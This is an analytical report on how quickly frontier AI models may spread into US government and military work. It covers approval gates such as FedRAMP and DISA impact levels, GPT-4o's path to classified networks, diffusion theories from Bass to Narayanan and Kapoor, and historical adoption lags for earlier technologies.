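# Planning for the rapid spread of advanced AI into government and security work

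## What it means for AI to spread into sensitive government work

Police forces, intelligence services and armies have used specialised AI for years for tasks such as reading licence plates and flagging odd payments. Newer, general-purpose models can each summarise reports, translate messages, write software and answer questions about almost any document. The most capable of these at a given time are called frontier models. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and xAI sell access to their models over a network, so an office can start using one without building anything, once an administrator has opened accounts for staff. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) opened its GenAI.mil platform in December 2025, it intended the service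 for more than 3 million people.

Safeguards take months or years to put in place. An agency has to hire and vet people who can test the model, decide which data may go into it, train users, and connect it to old record systems without exposing them. Planners who start this work after staff have the tool will be late. In *The AI Adoption Gap*, an essay on the US government, Vaintrob (2025) argues that agencies need this capacity in advance. She adds that keeping the technology out doesn't solve the problem by itself, because an agency that has fallen behind may adopt it in a hurry after a crisis or a change of political priorities, with less time for testing and security. When she wrote the essay in April 2025, eight months before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, she expected adoption to be slow overall and treated a sudden rush as a contingency to prepare for.

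### Diffusion and diffusion events

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population of users or organisations over time. Adoption is when one organisation or person starts using it. A sensitive domain is government or security work in which an error, leak or misuse could cause grave harm, such as intelligence, military operations, policing or the running of critical services. Whether a use counts as sensitive depends on the work, not on where it is done. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that one use of ChatGPT at the Pentagon was filling in travel forms, which is hardly sensitive. Counting every military account as use in a sensitive domain would therefore overstate the spread.

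A diffusion event is a period of months or less in which use of advanced AI in a sensitive domain rises severalfold or moves to a deeper level of use. This is a working definition for planning, and it is imprecise. A fivefold rise, from ten analysts to fifty, may matter far less than five people in a targeting cell letting software act on its own. Whoever applies the definition should therefore name the domain, the starting number and the level of use. The period is limited to months because agencies need longer than that to build safeguards, whereas a fivefold rise over ten years would give them time to adapt. To act on the definition, a planner needs a trigger, which is a measurable condition, fixed in advance, that sets off a planned action.

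Anyone searching American documents for such signs now needs to look for both "AI" and "Super Intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that has agencies use the second term in place of the first. The order leaves earlier documents unchanged, including NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security.

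### Four levels of use

The shallowest level is access. An intelligence analyst has an account and may open a chatbot, whether or not she ever does.

Regular use by individuals goes a step further. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one US official describes an order that the official's own team run every piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The order makes use regular, but the finished work still passes from desk to desk as it did before.

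Integration means that an organisation writes the system into its procedures. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) reported on 7 October that the Pentagon is launching a pilot that will use AI to manage how it classifies and handles sensitive information. Staff can choose not to use a chatbot, but they cannot easily opt out of the way their department classifies documents. AI is also becoming part of the Pentagon's procedures for software development. Department-wide guidance on AI-assisted programming took effect on 8 September, according to Harper (2026) in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

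At the deepest level, the system has authority to act. Such a system is an agent, meaning that it uses software tools to carry out a series of actions rather than only answering questions. Vaintrob imagines CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security, using AI to test continuously for vulnerabilities and to maintain key digital infrastructure. If CISA had only integrated the system, it would find a flaw in a network and propose a repair to an engineer. With authority to act, the system would install the repair, and the engineer would read about it afterwards. Many agents ask for approval before each step, so an organization can use an agent without giving it authority to act.

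A count at one level of adoption is a weak guide to the count at the next because each level has a different obstacle. Access depends on an administrator, and regular use depends on whether the tool helps people with the work they have. Integration requires connections to data and a change in the rules. Before the software is given authority to act, somebody senior has to be accountable for what it does.

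Readers can't tell from GenAI.mil's own figures how many of its AI systems act without asking permission. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the platform had reached more than 1.3 million users within five months and supported hundreds of thousands of agents. Yet in September an official with access told Vincent that it had no API (the interface through which other software can call a model), no way to build agents and no link to the e-mail inbox. Only weeks before, a Pentagon task force had been teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents. Perhaps features differ between groups of users, or perhaps the count of agents includes simple saved assistants that only answer questions.

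Counting chatbot accounts can also lead to underestimating AI's spread, because a model can reach the level of integration by being built into another system, even if few people ever have a chatbot account. For example, Palantir's Maven, which US forces use in operations, has frontier models built into it.

### Approval gates, FedRAMP and impact levels

An approval gate is a formal decision, such as a security authorisation or a contract, that staff need before they may use a system. There is often pent-up demand before approval, from staff or offices that would use the tool at once if they were allowed to. The official who complained about GenAI.mil pays for Anthropic's Claude at home and claims to do there in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but someone who believes it will need no persuading to use the tool at work once it is approved.

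The first US government approval a cloud service needs is usually from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. An accredited outside assessor checks the service against a standard list of security controls, which has a "Moderate" version and a stricter "High" version. The results go into a shared repository so that other agencies can reuse them instead of examining the service from scratch. ExecutiveGov, the trade site that published Edwards's article, reported in June 2026 that a new route called FedRAMP 20x had gone live and would eventually replace the older one.

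The Pentagon adds its own requirements, which the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). DISA first decides whether a service is secure enough to hold military data and, if so, grants it a provisional authorisation. Before an office can use the service, an official responsible for that office must weigh the risk to the office's own information and accept that risk by signing an authority to operate (ATO). If DISA and the department's chief information officer designate something as an enterprise service, every part of the department can rely on a single ATO.

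Each provisional authorisation applies to an impact level (IL), the Pentagon's grade for how sensitive the data on a computing service is allowed to be. The levels are 2, 4, 5 and 6, because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into neighbouring levels (FedScoop, *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*). IL2 covers public and other low-risk data. IL4 covers "controlled" information, which is unclassified but must be protected by officials under law or policy. IL5 covers controlled information that needs stronger protection and the unclassified data of national security systems. IL6 covers classified data up to SECRET, the grade below Top Secret.

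IL7 is harder to define. The Pentagon announced in May 2026 that eight technology companies would bring AI to its "Impact Level 6 and Impact Level 7" networks, but DISA's guide has no level 7. The guide covers nothing above SECRET, and DISA refers readers with more sensitive work to other policies and to the intelligence community's cloud services. An early edition had a section on information above SECRET, called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it to avoid confusion, according to its *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. Washington Technology's *Microsoft’s Azure OpenAI authorized for all defense operations* (2025) called level 6 the Pentagon's highest. Oracle, one of the eight companies, listed levels 2, 4, 5 and 6 for its own clouds, followed by "Top Secret and Special Access Programs" rather than a level 7. "IL7" is most likely shorthand for networks at Top Secret and above, but this is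 an inference from how people use the label, since neither DISA document defines it.

### GPT-4o's path to a secret network

The release-to-use lag is the time between a model's public release and its use in a given sensitive domain. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released to the public in May 2024, is a convenient model to follow because Microsoft has published most of the approval dates for Azure OpenAI, the cloud service it uses to offer OpenAI's models to government.

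Under DISA's rules, some part of the Pentagon must sponsor a service before DISA will consider it for level 4 or above. At level 6, only a provider under contract to a federal department or agency may offer a service.

Security authorisation comes next. Virtualization Review's *Azure OpenAI GPT4o Chases Other Cloud AI Services with Federal Security Approval* (2024) reported that Azure OpenAI received FedRAMP High approval in August 2024 and that GPT-4o became available in Microsoft's government cloud the same week. (Microsoft later dated the approval to September.) DISA had authorised the service at IL4 and IL5 by 3 September. A Microsoft employee, wesand (2024), wrote in *Azure OpenAI now authorized as a service at DoD IL4 and IL5* that this gave components "the ability to authorize use", so components still had to approve the service themselves. On 16 January 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced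 approval in its Top Secret cloud, under an intelligence community directive rather than an impact level. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, quoted the company naming GPT-4o as a model that users there could now use. Microsoft (2025) wrote in April that DISA had authorised the service for IL6 in early February.

Permission for use on the Top Secret network came eight months after public release, and the service was authorised for SECRET data just under nine months after release. The more sensitive network came first because a different authority decides on it. These dates mark only when use was permitted, so the actual lag in any particular office was longer, because the remaining steps also took time.

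Microsoft could move this quickly because it already had a secret cloud to host the model. IL6 requires the provider's whole infrastructure to be dedicated to IL6 work and separate from its other clouds. Microsoft's secret cloud has three accredited regions more than 500 miles apart, a direct connection to the Pentagon's SECRET network and cleared US citizens as operators, according to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*. A supplier without such a cloud would have to build, staff and accredit one first. The same applies to other countries, so nine months is not a reliable estimate for them. An agency would not need a deal with the developer to use an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run its published parameters without the developer's consent, but the agency would still need the secure machines and the authorisation.

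DISA's authorisation decision covers the security of the service and the risk it may bring to military networks, but not the accuracy of the model's work. An office can find out whether the model summarises an intelligence report correctly only by testing it on material like its own. The office may also have to replace protections that commercial customers take for granted. In its government cloud, Microsoft leaves some abuse monitoring features off and makes the customer responsible for detecting misuse, though automated content filtering stays on by default.

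Staff can wait longer for access to an AI tool than announcements suggest. In December 2025 Pentagon officials promised that ChatGPT would soon join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, but staff could not log in to it until 31 August 2026. By then OpenAI's models had held IL5 approval through Azure for almost two years. That approval did not extend to ChatGPT because DISA authorises a particular service rather than the company or model behind it. Even an application that runs on an approved cloud needs its own assessment.

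Training may come even later. The Pacific Fleet's session took place in July 2026, seven months after the first accounts opened. The official who made the team run everything through AI did so partly to force people to learn, "because it's a different skill".

### What an order can shorten

A minister or secretary can speed up any step that is a decision. The Pentagon announced its agreements with all eight companies on a single day. Leaders can move a service to the front of the queue, accept another agency's assessment, designate an enterprise service, or have assessors do the FedRAMP and Pentagon reviews in parallel, which DISA already encourages. Once a platform works, opening accounts on it takes days. An authorization to operate (ATO) is an acceptance of risk, so an official under pressure can also sign one on thinner evidence, which shortens the schedule without making the system safer.

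Hardware, staff and data respond more slowly. An order can fund accredited data centres, cleared operators and experienced testers, but it does not produce them. Vaintrob names scarce technical talent, outdated IT and disorganised or undigitised records among the lasting causes of delay in government. The state of the records matters most for integration, because a system built into an agency's procedures needs digital, consistent records that it is permitted to use, while a chatbot works with whatever text its user pastes in. This is a good reason to expect access to jump well before integration does.

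Orders to stop using an AI product face the same limits. Early in 2026, during a dispute over contract terms, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. About six months later, on 10 September, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that roughly 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers.

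## Theories of how fast a technology spreads, and what they predict for AI

GPT-4o took eight to nine months to get the approvals needed for use on secret American networks. Planners cannot infer from this how many people will want such a tool when it is approved, or how extensively they will use it afterwards. Researchers in marketing, economics and political science have theories that bear on both questions, but they developed them by studying products such as clothes dryers, electric motors and aircraft carriers. Each theory therefore needs some checking before anyone applies it to a chatbot in an intelligence agency.

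### The S-curve and the Bass model

A graph of the share of people who have adopted a successful product over time usually looks like a stretched S. It is nearly flat at first, then steep, and it flattens again when few people are left to adopt the product. The sociologist Everett Rogers made this S-curve famous in *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962). He attributed its shape to social influence, since a few people try new things on their own initiative and most wait until they have seen someone else do it.

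Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, turned this idea into an equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Let F(t) be the share of eventual users who have adopted by time t. Bass supposed that a person who has not yet adopted does so at a rate of p + qF(t). The number p stands for outside influence, such as advertising, news or an order from above, which works even when nobody nearby uses the product. The number q stands for imitation, which matters more as F grows. For a product that starts with no users, the solution is:

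F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

The share of eventual users who adopt per year is (p + qF)(1 − F). The first factor rises over time because there are more people to imitate, while the second falls because fewer people are left to adopt. If q is larger than p, adoption is fastest at t = ln(q/p)/(p+q). If p is larger, adoption is fastest at the start and slows from then on, so the curve is not S-shaped.

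Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-Analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, averaged 213 published estimates and got p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 per year. At those values, 3.6% of eventual users have adopted after one year, 8.5% after two and 33% after five. Adoption is fastest after about 6.2 years, when 46% have adopted and about 11% of eventual users are adopting per year. After the first year, the number of users never triples within twelve months. If a diffusion event means a severalfold rise in use within months, an average product therefore has none after its earliest days.

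The model describes a completed adoption curve much better than it predicts one. An office where everyone will eventually use a tool, and where the average values apply, would report 3.6% of staff using it after one year and 8.5% after two. An office where only 30% of staff will ever use the tool, but where they adopt it faster (p = 0.10 and q = 0.50), would report 3.6% and 8.4%. After ten years the figures would be 81% and 30%. Mahajan, Muller and Bass (1990) warned in *New Product Diffusion Models in Marketing* that by the time there are enough observations to estimate the curve reliably, it is too late to forecast with it. An S-curve fitted to a year or two of government account figures has this problem, so its estimate of the long-run ceiling is close to a guess.

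### What an approval gate does to the curve

Suppose an agency forbids a tool until year 5 and interest in the tool follows the average values. By then, about 33% of eventual users are already waiting for it. When the agency lifts the ban, use can jump from nothing to a third of eventual users as fast as administrators can create accounts. The agency then has a diffusion event even though interest among its staff never grew faster than usual.

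The 33% figure holds only if demand grows during the ban exactly as fast as use would have grown without it. In Bass's equation, this means staff must respond to users outside the agency as strongly as they would have responded to colleagues. That is plausible for a general-purpose chatbot, which staff can try at home and their friends use in other jobs, but much less plausible for targeting software with no civilian version.

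If staff imitate only their colleagues, no imitation happens during the ban, because no colleague is using the tool. Only outside influence then builds demand, and the share of staff waiting to adopt the tool after five years is 1 − e^(−0.03 × 5), or 14%. If staff don't consider a forbidden tool at all, the S-curve starts five years late and adoption doesn't jump when the ban ends.

| How demand behaves during the ban | Just after opening (year 5) | Year 6 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
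|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as use would have without a ban | 33% | 44% | 55% | 81% |
| Grows from outside influence only | 14% | 22% | 32% | 64% |
| Does not grow | 0% | 4% | 9% | 33% |

Regular use in the first few weeks after a gate opens shows whether demand had built up beforehand. It jumps if demand had built up, and otherwise climbs slowly from near zero. Access is a poor measure of this demand because an agency that automatically opens accounts for everyone will report a jump in access whether or not its staff want them.

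A ban could also raise or lower demand in ways the equation leaves out. Staff who have heard for five years that a tool is dangerous may avoid it even after the rules change. Others may have been using it quietly all along, in which case the official count would jump when the ban ends, though actual use would barely change. The official who paid for Claude at home is a sign of pent-up demand in the Pentagon, but one person is not enough to estimate p or q.

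Bass also assumed a fixed product, a fixed number of eventual users and a single moment of adoption. Developers replace AI models every few months, so the tool that staff receive in year 5 is not the one they first wanted, and the number of people with a use for it may have grown. Someone who logs in once and never returns still counts as an adopter. For these reasons the model fits access best and regular use less well. It is of little use for predicting integration or authority to act, because an organisation has to decide on these and imitation between individuals matters less. It also treats the opening date as given, although impatient staff and the example of other agencies may bring it forward.

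### Why some armed forces adopt and others do not

Bass treated potential adopters as alike. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain why some armed forces take up an innovation that others do not. In his theory, adoption depends on financial intensity and organisational capital. Financial intensity is what each unit of the hardware costs and whether it has commercial uses that spread the expense. Organisational capital is a force's capacity to change how it works, which Horowitz expected to be greater in organisations that are young, spend money on experiments, and define their purpose broadly enough to survive a change of method.

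An innovation that is expensive but leaves an organisation's routines mostly intact spreads to whoever can pay for it. When an innovation is cheap but disruptive, wealth matters little, and old, successful organisations may hold back. Horowitz's example was suicide bombing, which costs almost nothing. Newer groups adopted it, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA never did. Aircraft carriers require both money and a reorganised navy, and few countries have ever operated them well.

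For AI, the theory predicts different rates of adoption at different levels of use. Opening chatbot accounts is cheap for a country that already has secure clouds, and the work can go on as before, so access should spread quickly and widely. Giving AI authority to act requires an organisation to change who decides and who answers for mistakes, so the theory predicts slow and uneven adoption, with young or experimental units ahead of large services that are proud of their existing methods. A country without a secret cloud faces a financial barrier even to basic access, though open-weight models lower it.

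Horowitz applied his theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argued that military uses built on commercial AI would spread quickly, and that uses with no civilian counterpart would spread more slowly and give early adopters a longer lead. Frontier models are commercial products, which puts them in the first group. A system that chooses targets is harder to place, because its model may be commercial while its data, testing and rules of use are not.

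The theory is better at predicting who will adopt a technology than when. It rests on a handful of historical cases, and organisational capital is hard to measure before adoption, so it is tempting to call an organisation flexible because it adopted. The theory gives conflicting predictions for the Pentagon, the most important case here, because the Pentagon is old and enormous but spends heavily on experiments. Horowitz's theory would be in doubt if old services with narrow missions gave AI authority to act as readily as new units did.

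### What electricity suggests

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, starts from the type of technology. A general-purpose technology has uses almost everywhere, keeps improving, and reaches its full benefit only after people invent other things to go with it. Steam power, electricity and computers are the usual examples. Schneider and Mittelsteadt's *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race* quotes Ding on electricity, which took more than five decades to change manufacturing productivity significantly. Workers had to learn new skills, and factory owners had to rearrange their floors. Electricity also needed complementary inventions such as the steam turbine, which made central power stations possible.

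Ding argues that the countries that gained most from past technological revolutions were those that spread a technology through the whole economy, whether or not they invented it. Schneider and Mittelsteadt give the example of chemistry in the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in invention but the United States trained more chemical engineers and applied European breakthroughs across its industries.

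Ding and Allan Dafoe applied the argument to armed forces in *Engines of Power* (2023), using electricity as their case study. They concluded that the military effects of a general-purpose technology are broad and delayed, and depend heavily on the civilian industry a military can draw on. On this view, a defence ministry cannot get far ahead of its country's engineers and suppliers in using such a technology.

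The comparison with electricity is weaker for installation than for integration. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the plant, while a chatbot arrives over a network that the office already has. But to integrate AI into its work, an agency needs consistent digital records, much as a factory needed a new layout, and many agencies don't have those records.

The five decades measure the time until productivity rose, but people were using electric motors long before that. An office can leak secrets through an AI tool, or act on the tool's mistakes, in the first week of use, so the risks may arrive long before the benefits. Ding's history is good evidence that deep reorganisation takes years, but it gives little reason to rule out a sudden rise in shallow use.

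### The case that high-stakes use will spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known argument for slow diffusion in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and expect its transformative effects to take decades. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of the essay, points out that most people would have called that timeline fast before ChatGPT.

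Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide a technology's route from laboratory to society into four stages. The first is a new capability, such as a large language model. Somebody then turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor, and early adopters use that product to make simple apps. In the last stage, adaptation, organisations, laws and habits change to suit the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that better models will not remove the obstacles in the later stages, because those obstacles lie outside the model. To show how long such obstacles can last, they point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay causes.

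Errors in high-stakes work can do serious harm and are hard to foresee, which further slows the spread of AI. The original essay describes a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to rely partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in effect it was detecting that the doctor already suspected an infection. A hospital that has had this experience will test the next tool for longer, and Narayanan and Kapoor think it should.

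They also think people misread the adoption figures. A majority of American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but this includes transcribing dictated notes. About 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and medical device regulation hold doctors back from handing decisions to AI. Even among ordinary ChatGPT users, fewer than 1% used the slower "thinking" models on a given day almost a year after OpenAI released them.

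The guide's point about ChatGPT's early growth is less secure, because growth later sped up. The service reached 100 million users in about two months, which the guide attributes to curious early users who had heard the buzz, noting that the total was only about 200 million a year later. In Bass's terms, that is a product with high outside influence and little imitation. But by August 2025, a month before the guide appeared, OpenAI was claiming about 700 million weekly users. The guide's other objection, that a count of users doesn't show whether anyone has reorganised their work, still holds.

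The medical example carries over only partly to security work. Patients who are harmed can sue and regulators can inspect devices, but someone whom an AI system wrongly puts on a watch list may never find out, and secrecy keeps most outside inspectors away. Armed forces have formal constraints of their own, including the laws of war and a chain of command with a named person at each step. But a minister can quickly waive a testing requirement, while a hospital director can't waive malpractice law. The lasting obstacles in sensitive government work are therefore probably practical, such as poor records and a shortage of testers, more than formal.

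Software engineering suggests how much formal barriers matter to the speed of adoption. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) call adoption in that profession "exceptionally rapid" and say the sector has very few regulatory barriers. They use the case to argue that fast adoption has not brought mass layoffs, but they also concede an important point about speed, which is that people adopt capable tools quickly when there are few barriers. An order that removes barriers from government work would make it somewhat more like software engineering, though programmers can usually test code by running it, while an analyst often has to wait months to learn whether an assessment was right.

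Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) also concede in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can cause harm without going through an organisation's slow process for adopting technology. A criminal group that uses AI to break into networks doesn't have to go through procurement, as the defending agency does. The theory that predicts slow adoption by defenders therefore also predicts that they will come under pressure to catch up.

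The guide offers a reason why adoption feels so sudden, and it applies especially to government. People who went online in the 1990s learned gradually while they waited years for cheaper computers and faster connections. Today a company can give every customer a new capability on the same day. Government staff who have to wait for a tool to be approved can't learn gradually, because they have no early, limited version to practise on at work. Once approval comes, they receive a mature and powerful tool all at once.

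### The case that it will spread quickly

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, sets out both sides of what it calls the diffusion crux, the broad question of how quickly artificial general intelligence (AGI) would transform the economy and society. AGI here means systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models wrote most of the first draft and RAND's researchers checked and revised it, so the review is more useful as a summary of positions than as independent evidence.

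The simplest argument that AI will spread quickly is that it is software, which can reach users without new roads or power lines. ChatGPT's first two months show how fast adoption can be without such barriers. Competition also encourages speed, because a company that sees a rival cut its costs, or a general who hears that an opponent plans faster with AI, has a reason to adopt it before the evidence is complete. In Bass's model, competition would appear as a larger q, because organisations would imitate their rivals as well as the neighbours they trust.

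The spread of past technologies depended on people reorganising work around them. A bolder argument is that a sufficiently capable AI system, of a kind that does not exist yet, might do some of the reorganising itself by cleaning up the records it needs, adapting to an office's habits and learning on the job. If so, the decades that electricity took to spread would be a poor guide to AI's pace. Such a system would remove some obstacles in government sooner than others. It could plausibly convert a badly kept archive into consistent digital files, but it could not grant itself a security authorisation or take legal responsibility for an air strike unless people decided to let it.

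Current evidence doesn't settle whether AI will spread quickly or slowly, because both sides would expect measured productivity to be flat at this stage. Sarma and colleagues report very fast uptake, but mixed results in workplace trials and hardly any trace in national statistics. People who expect slow diffusion think this repeats the usual historical pattern. People who expect fast diffusion point to the productivity J-curve, the idea that organisations first spend time and money on training and reorganisation, so measured productivity stalls or dips before it climbs.

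Defence planners apply the argument for speed to the arrival of new threats. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) write in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a Los Alamos National Laboratory paper, that defence planning has relied on a country developing its own weapons and defences in step with the pace of science, which determines what its adversaries could build. They claim that AI will put the two out of step.

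They imagine an analyst some years ago extending the trends of the time. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest problems in a protein-structure contest rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to reach what Google DeepMind's AlphaFold achieved within a few years. The reported speed-up from FourCastNet, an AI model for weather simulation, was 45,000 times. Faster computers alone would not have delivered that until 2045. Weapons programs move much more slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use these submarines until late in the century. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take ten years.

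The examples come from the areas where AI has done best, and all of them concern discovery. An adversary that learns something from an AI model still has to build a weapon, test it and train people to use it, and those steps are slow for adversaries too. The claim is strongest for software attacks, which can be used soon after they are devised, and weakest for weapons that need heavy industry, such as warships. The claim would be weaker if AI kept producing discoveries at this rate for years and new weapons still took as long as ever to enter service.

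The paper also raises concerns about slow adoption at home. It says that defence organisations can hardly use the most powerful models for important work, mainly because they lack computing infrastructure and because policy and procurement are slow. The paper was written in November 2025, a month before GenAI.mil opened. The platform quickly eased the access problem, but providing chatbot accounts is very different from supporting the large-scale scientific work that the paper discusses.

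### Delay followed by a rush

Vaintrob accepts much of the slow view. She expects government to lag because staff have little to gain from trying something new and a lot to lose if it goes wrong, while companies that adopt early earn money and experience that make the next step easier. If AI also improves at an increasing rate, an agency that stays two years behind will fall further and further behind in what its tools can do. She concludes that pressure to catch up will grow until something prompts the agency to adopt AI in a hurry.

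The approval-gate example supports part of this, since a longer ban leads to a bigger jump, but only if demand grows throughout the ban. In that case, a two-year ban leaves about 9% of eventual users waiting, a five-year ban 33% and an eight-year ban 65%. The example doesn't show whether a crisis will cause the jump or whether officials will cut corners when it comes.

Vaintrob separately argues that a late rush would be more dangerous than an early one. She expects fewer companies to make frontier models by then, which would leave the government less able to bargain with them or oversee them. The systems would be more capable and more likely to act on their own, so they would need more testing, and a less stable world would make failures more harmful. But she also warns that steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with AI and lead them to want more automation than they can safely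 handle.

When the essay appeared, a reader objected in an online discussion that Vaintrob had given no evidence for its central claim, that gradual adoption is much safer than a rapid scale-up. Vaintrob replied that she was fairly confident of this but did not argue the case further. The same reader asked why a conspicuous failure would make an agency want more of the technology. Vaintrob explained that she meant other kinds of failure, such as foreign hackers breaking into government systems and embarrassing the administration, or a terrorist attack succeeding because an agency had been too slow.

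The objection is partly fair. The essay gives reasons but no cases, and waiting also has benefits. An agency that waits can learn from early adopters' mistakes, buy a product with fewer faults and copy safeguards that already work. But waiting helps only if the agency uses the time to do so. An agency that uses a three-year ban to clean up its records and train testers may well be safer than an early adopter, but it gains very little if it merely keeps the ban in place. Vaintrob recommends preparing for a rush in advance, with measures such as standby teams of experts, which is sensible even for someone who doubts that delay makes a rush more likely.

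### What would count against each view

A dispute is not much use to a planner if both sides can explain away any new evidence. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to move towards their view because a new model disappoints, or away from it because one impresses, since their claim is about what happens after a capability exists. They do accept two tests. One is whether agents become able enough to transform particular fields, which would make the argument about outside obstacles much harder to defend. The other is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own design. If developers achieve that, they say, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong.

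Sensitive government work offers a narrower test of the slow view, one that doesn't require settling the question of self-improvement. The slow view would be in serious doubt if several agencies gave AI systems authority to act in high-stakes tasks within a year or so of first access, and kept that authority in place after the first bad error. Even a steep rise in the number of accounts would not count against it, because Narayanan and Kapoor already grant that companies can put a new tool in front of millions of people almost at once.

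The boldest form of the rapid view is harder to test. Sarma and colleagues think evidence may not gradually settle the diffusion question, because proponents of this view can always reply that today's figures are uninformative about far more capable systems. The claims about software and competition can be tested. Suppose leaders remove the barriers to adoption, pay for the infrastructure and order staff to use capable agents, while a rival power does the same. If staff are still mainly summarising documents and drafting e-mails three years later, software speed and competition were not enough to make AI spread rapidly.

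A researcher could test Vaintrob's argument by comparing agencies that banned AI tools for a long time with similar agencies that allowed them early. She predicts that the agencies with long bans will adopt the tools more abruptly, especially after a crisis, and with less testing. The argument fails if they adopt at the same pace as the others did, or if crises mostly lead agencies to tighten their rules. The comparison has to include agencies whose bans never ended in a rush, because a researcher who looks only at famous rushes will find a delay before nearly all of them and won't learn how often delays lead to rushes.

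## How long earlier technologies took to enter government and the armed forces

The history of earlier technologies provides a partial check on these theories. Economists have measured how long technologies took to reach whole countries, and auditors and officials have recorded when a few technologies entered government.

### Two centuries of national adoption

The best-known measurements come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, which covers 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships and railways to personal computers and MRI scanners. It found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average. A 2008 draft of the paper put the average at 47 years and the median at 35, so some very long lags pull the average up.

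Comin and Hobijn define an adoption lag as the number of years between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country. They infer the year of adoption from how use grew afterwards. In their model, after adjusting for income and a steady trend, the logarithm of a technology's use rises with ln(t − T), where t is the current year and T is the year of adoption. That curve rises steeply just after T and then flattens, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply must have adopted recently. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, while Japan adopted them in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

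The method gave an impossible result for a little under a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology, dating adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. Comin and Hobijn dropped those cases and a few with imprecise estimates, leaving 836.

The lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country has shortened steadily. According to the draft, a technology invented ten years later arrived 4.3 years faster on average, and the pace was almost the same before and after 1950. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The trend has to slow at some point, because a 15-year lag shrinking at this pace would reach zero for technologies invented 35 years later. Differences between technologies accounted for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between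 countries accounted for 18%.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the method to 31 technologies and got an average of 41 years. Their estimates are 6 years for the internet, 7 for 3G mobile networks and 2 for 4G. (Their abstract gives 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, which does not fit their own figures for 3G and 4G, the only two in the data.)

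Part of this acceleration depends on where the count starts. Fink and colleagues count electric cars from a 1973 General Motors prototype and get 37 years, but they count 4G from its commercial launch in 2009. For mobile networks, they also count everyone within reach of a signal, including people who don't use it. The eight to nine months for GPT-4o start at its public release, long after the language model was invented, so they are not comparable with Comin and Hobijn's 45 years.

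A technology can reach a country early without being used heavily there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), Comin and Mestieri measured separately how long a technology takes to reach a country and how intensively people there use it. Fink and colleagues found that developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced economies do. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the S-curve no longer fits a technology's spread once the measure includes intensity of use.

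None of these studies separates governments from the rest of the economy. The evidence on governments is a handful of cases, and those discussed here are all American.

### Cloud computing since 2011

In December 2010 the White House announced its "Cloud First" policy for moving federal computing to the cloud, meaning shared machines that a supplier runs and agencies rent. Each agency had a year to move one service and 18 months to move two more. In a strategy published in February 2011, the White House estimated that $20 billion of the government's $80 billion in yearly IT spending could go to the cloud.

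In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, reviewed seven agencies and found that they spent 2% of their IT budgets on cloud services, up from 1% in 2012. The agencies had not yet considered the cloud for about two-thirds of their IT investments, mainly because they planned to wait until existing systems needed replacing. Security review also took time to set up. FedRAMP, the federal program that reviews the security of cloud services, only began operating in June 2012.

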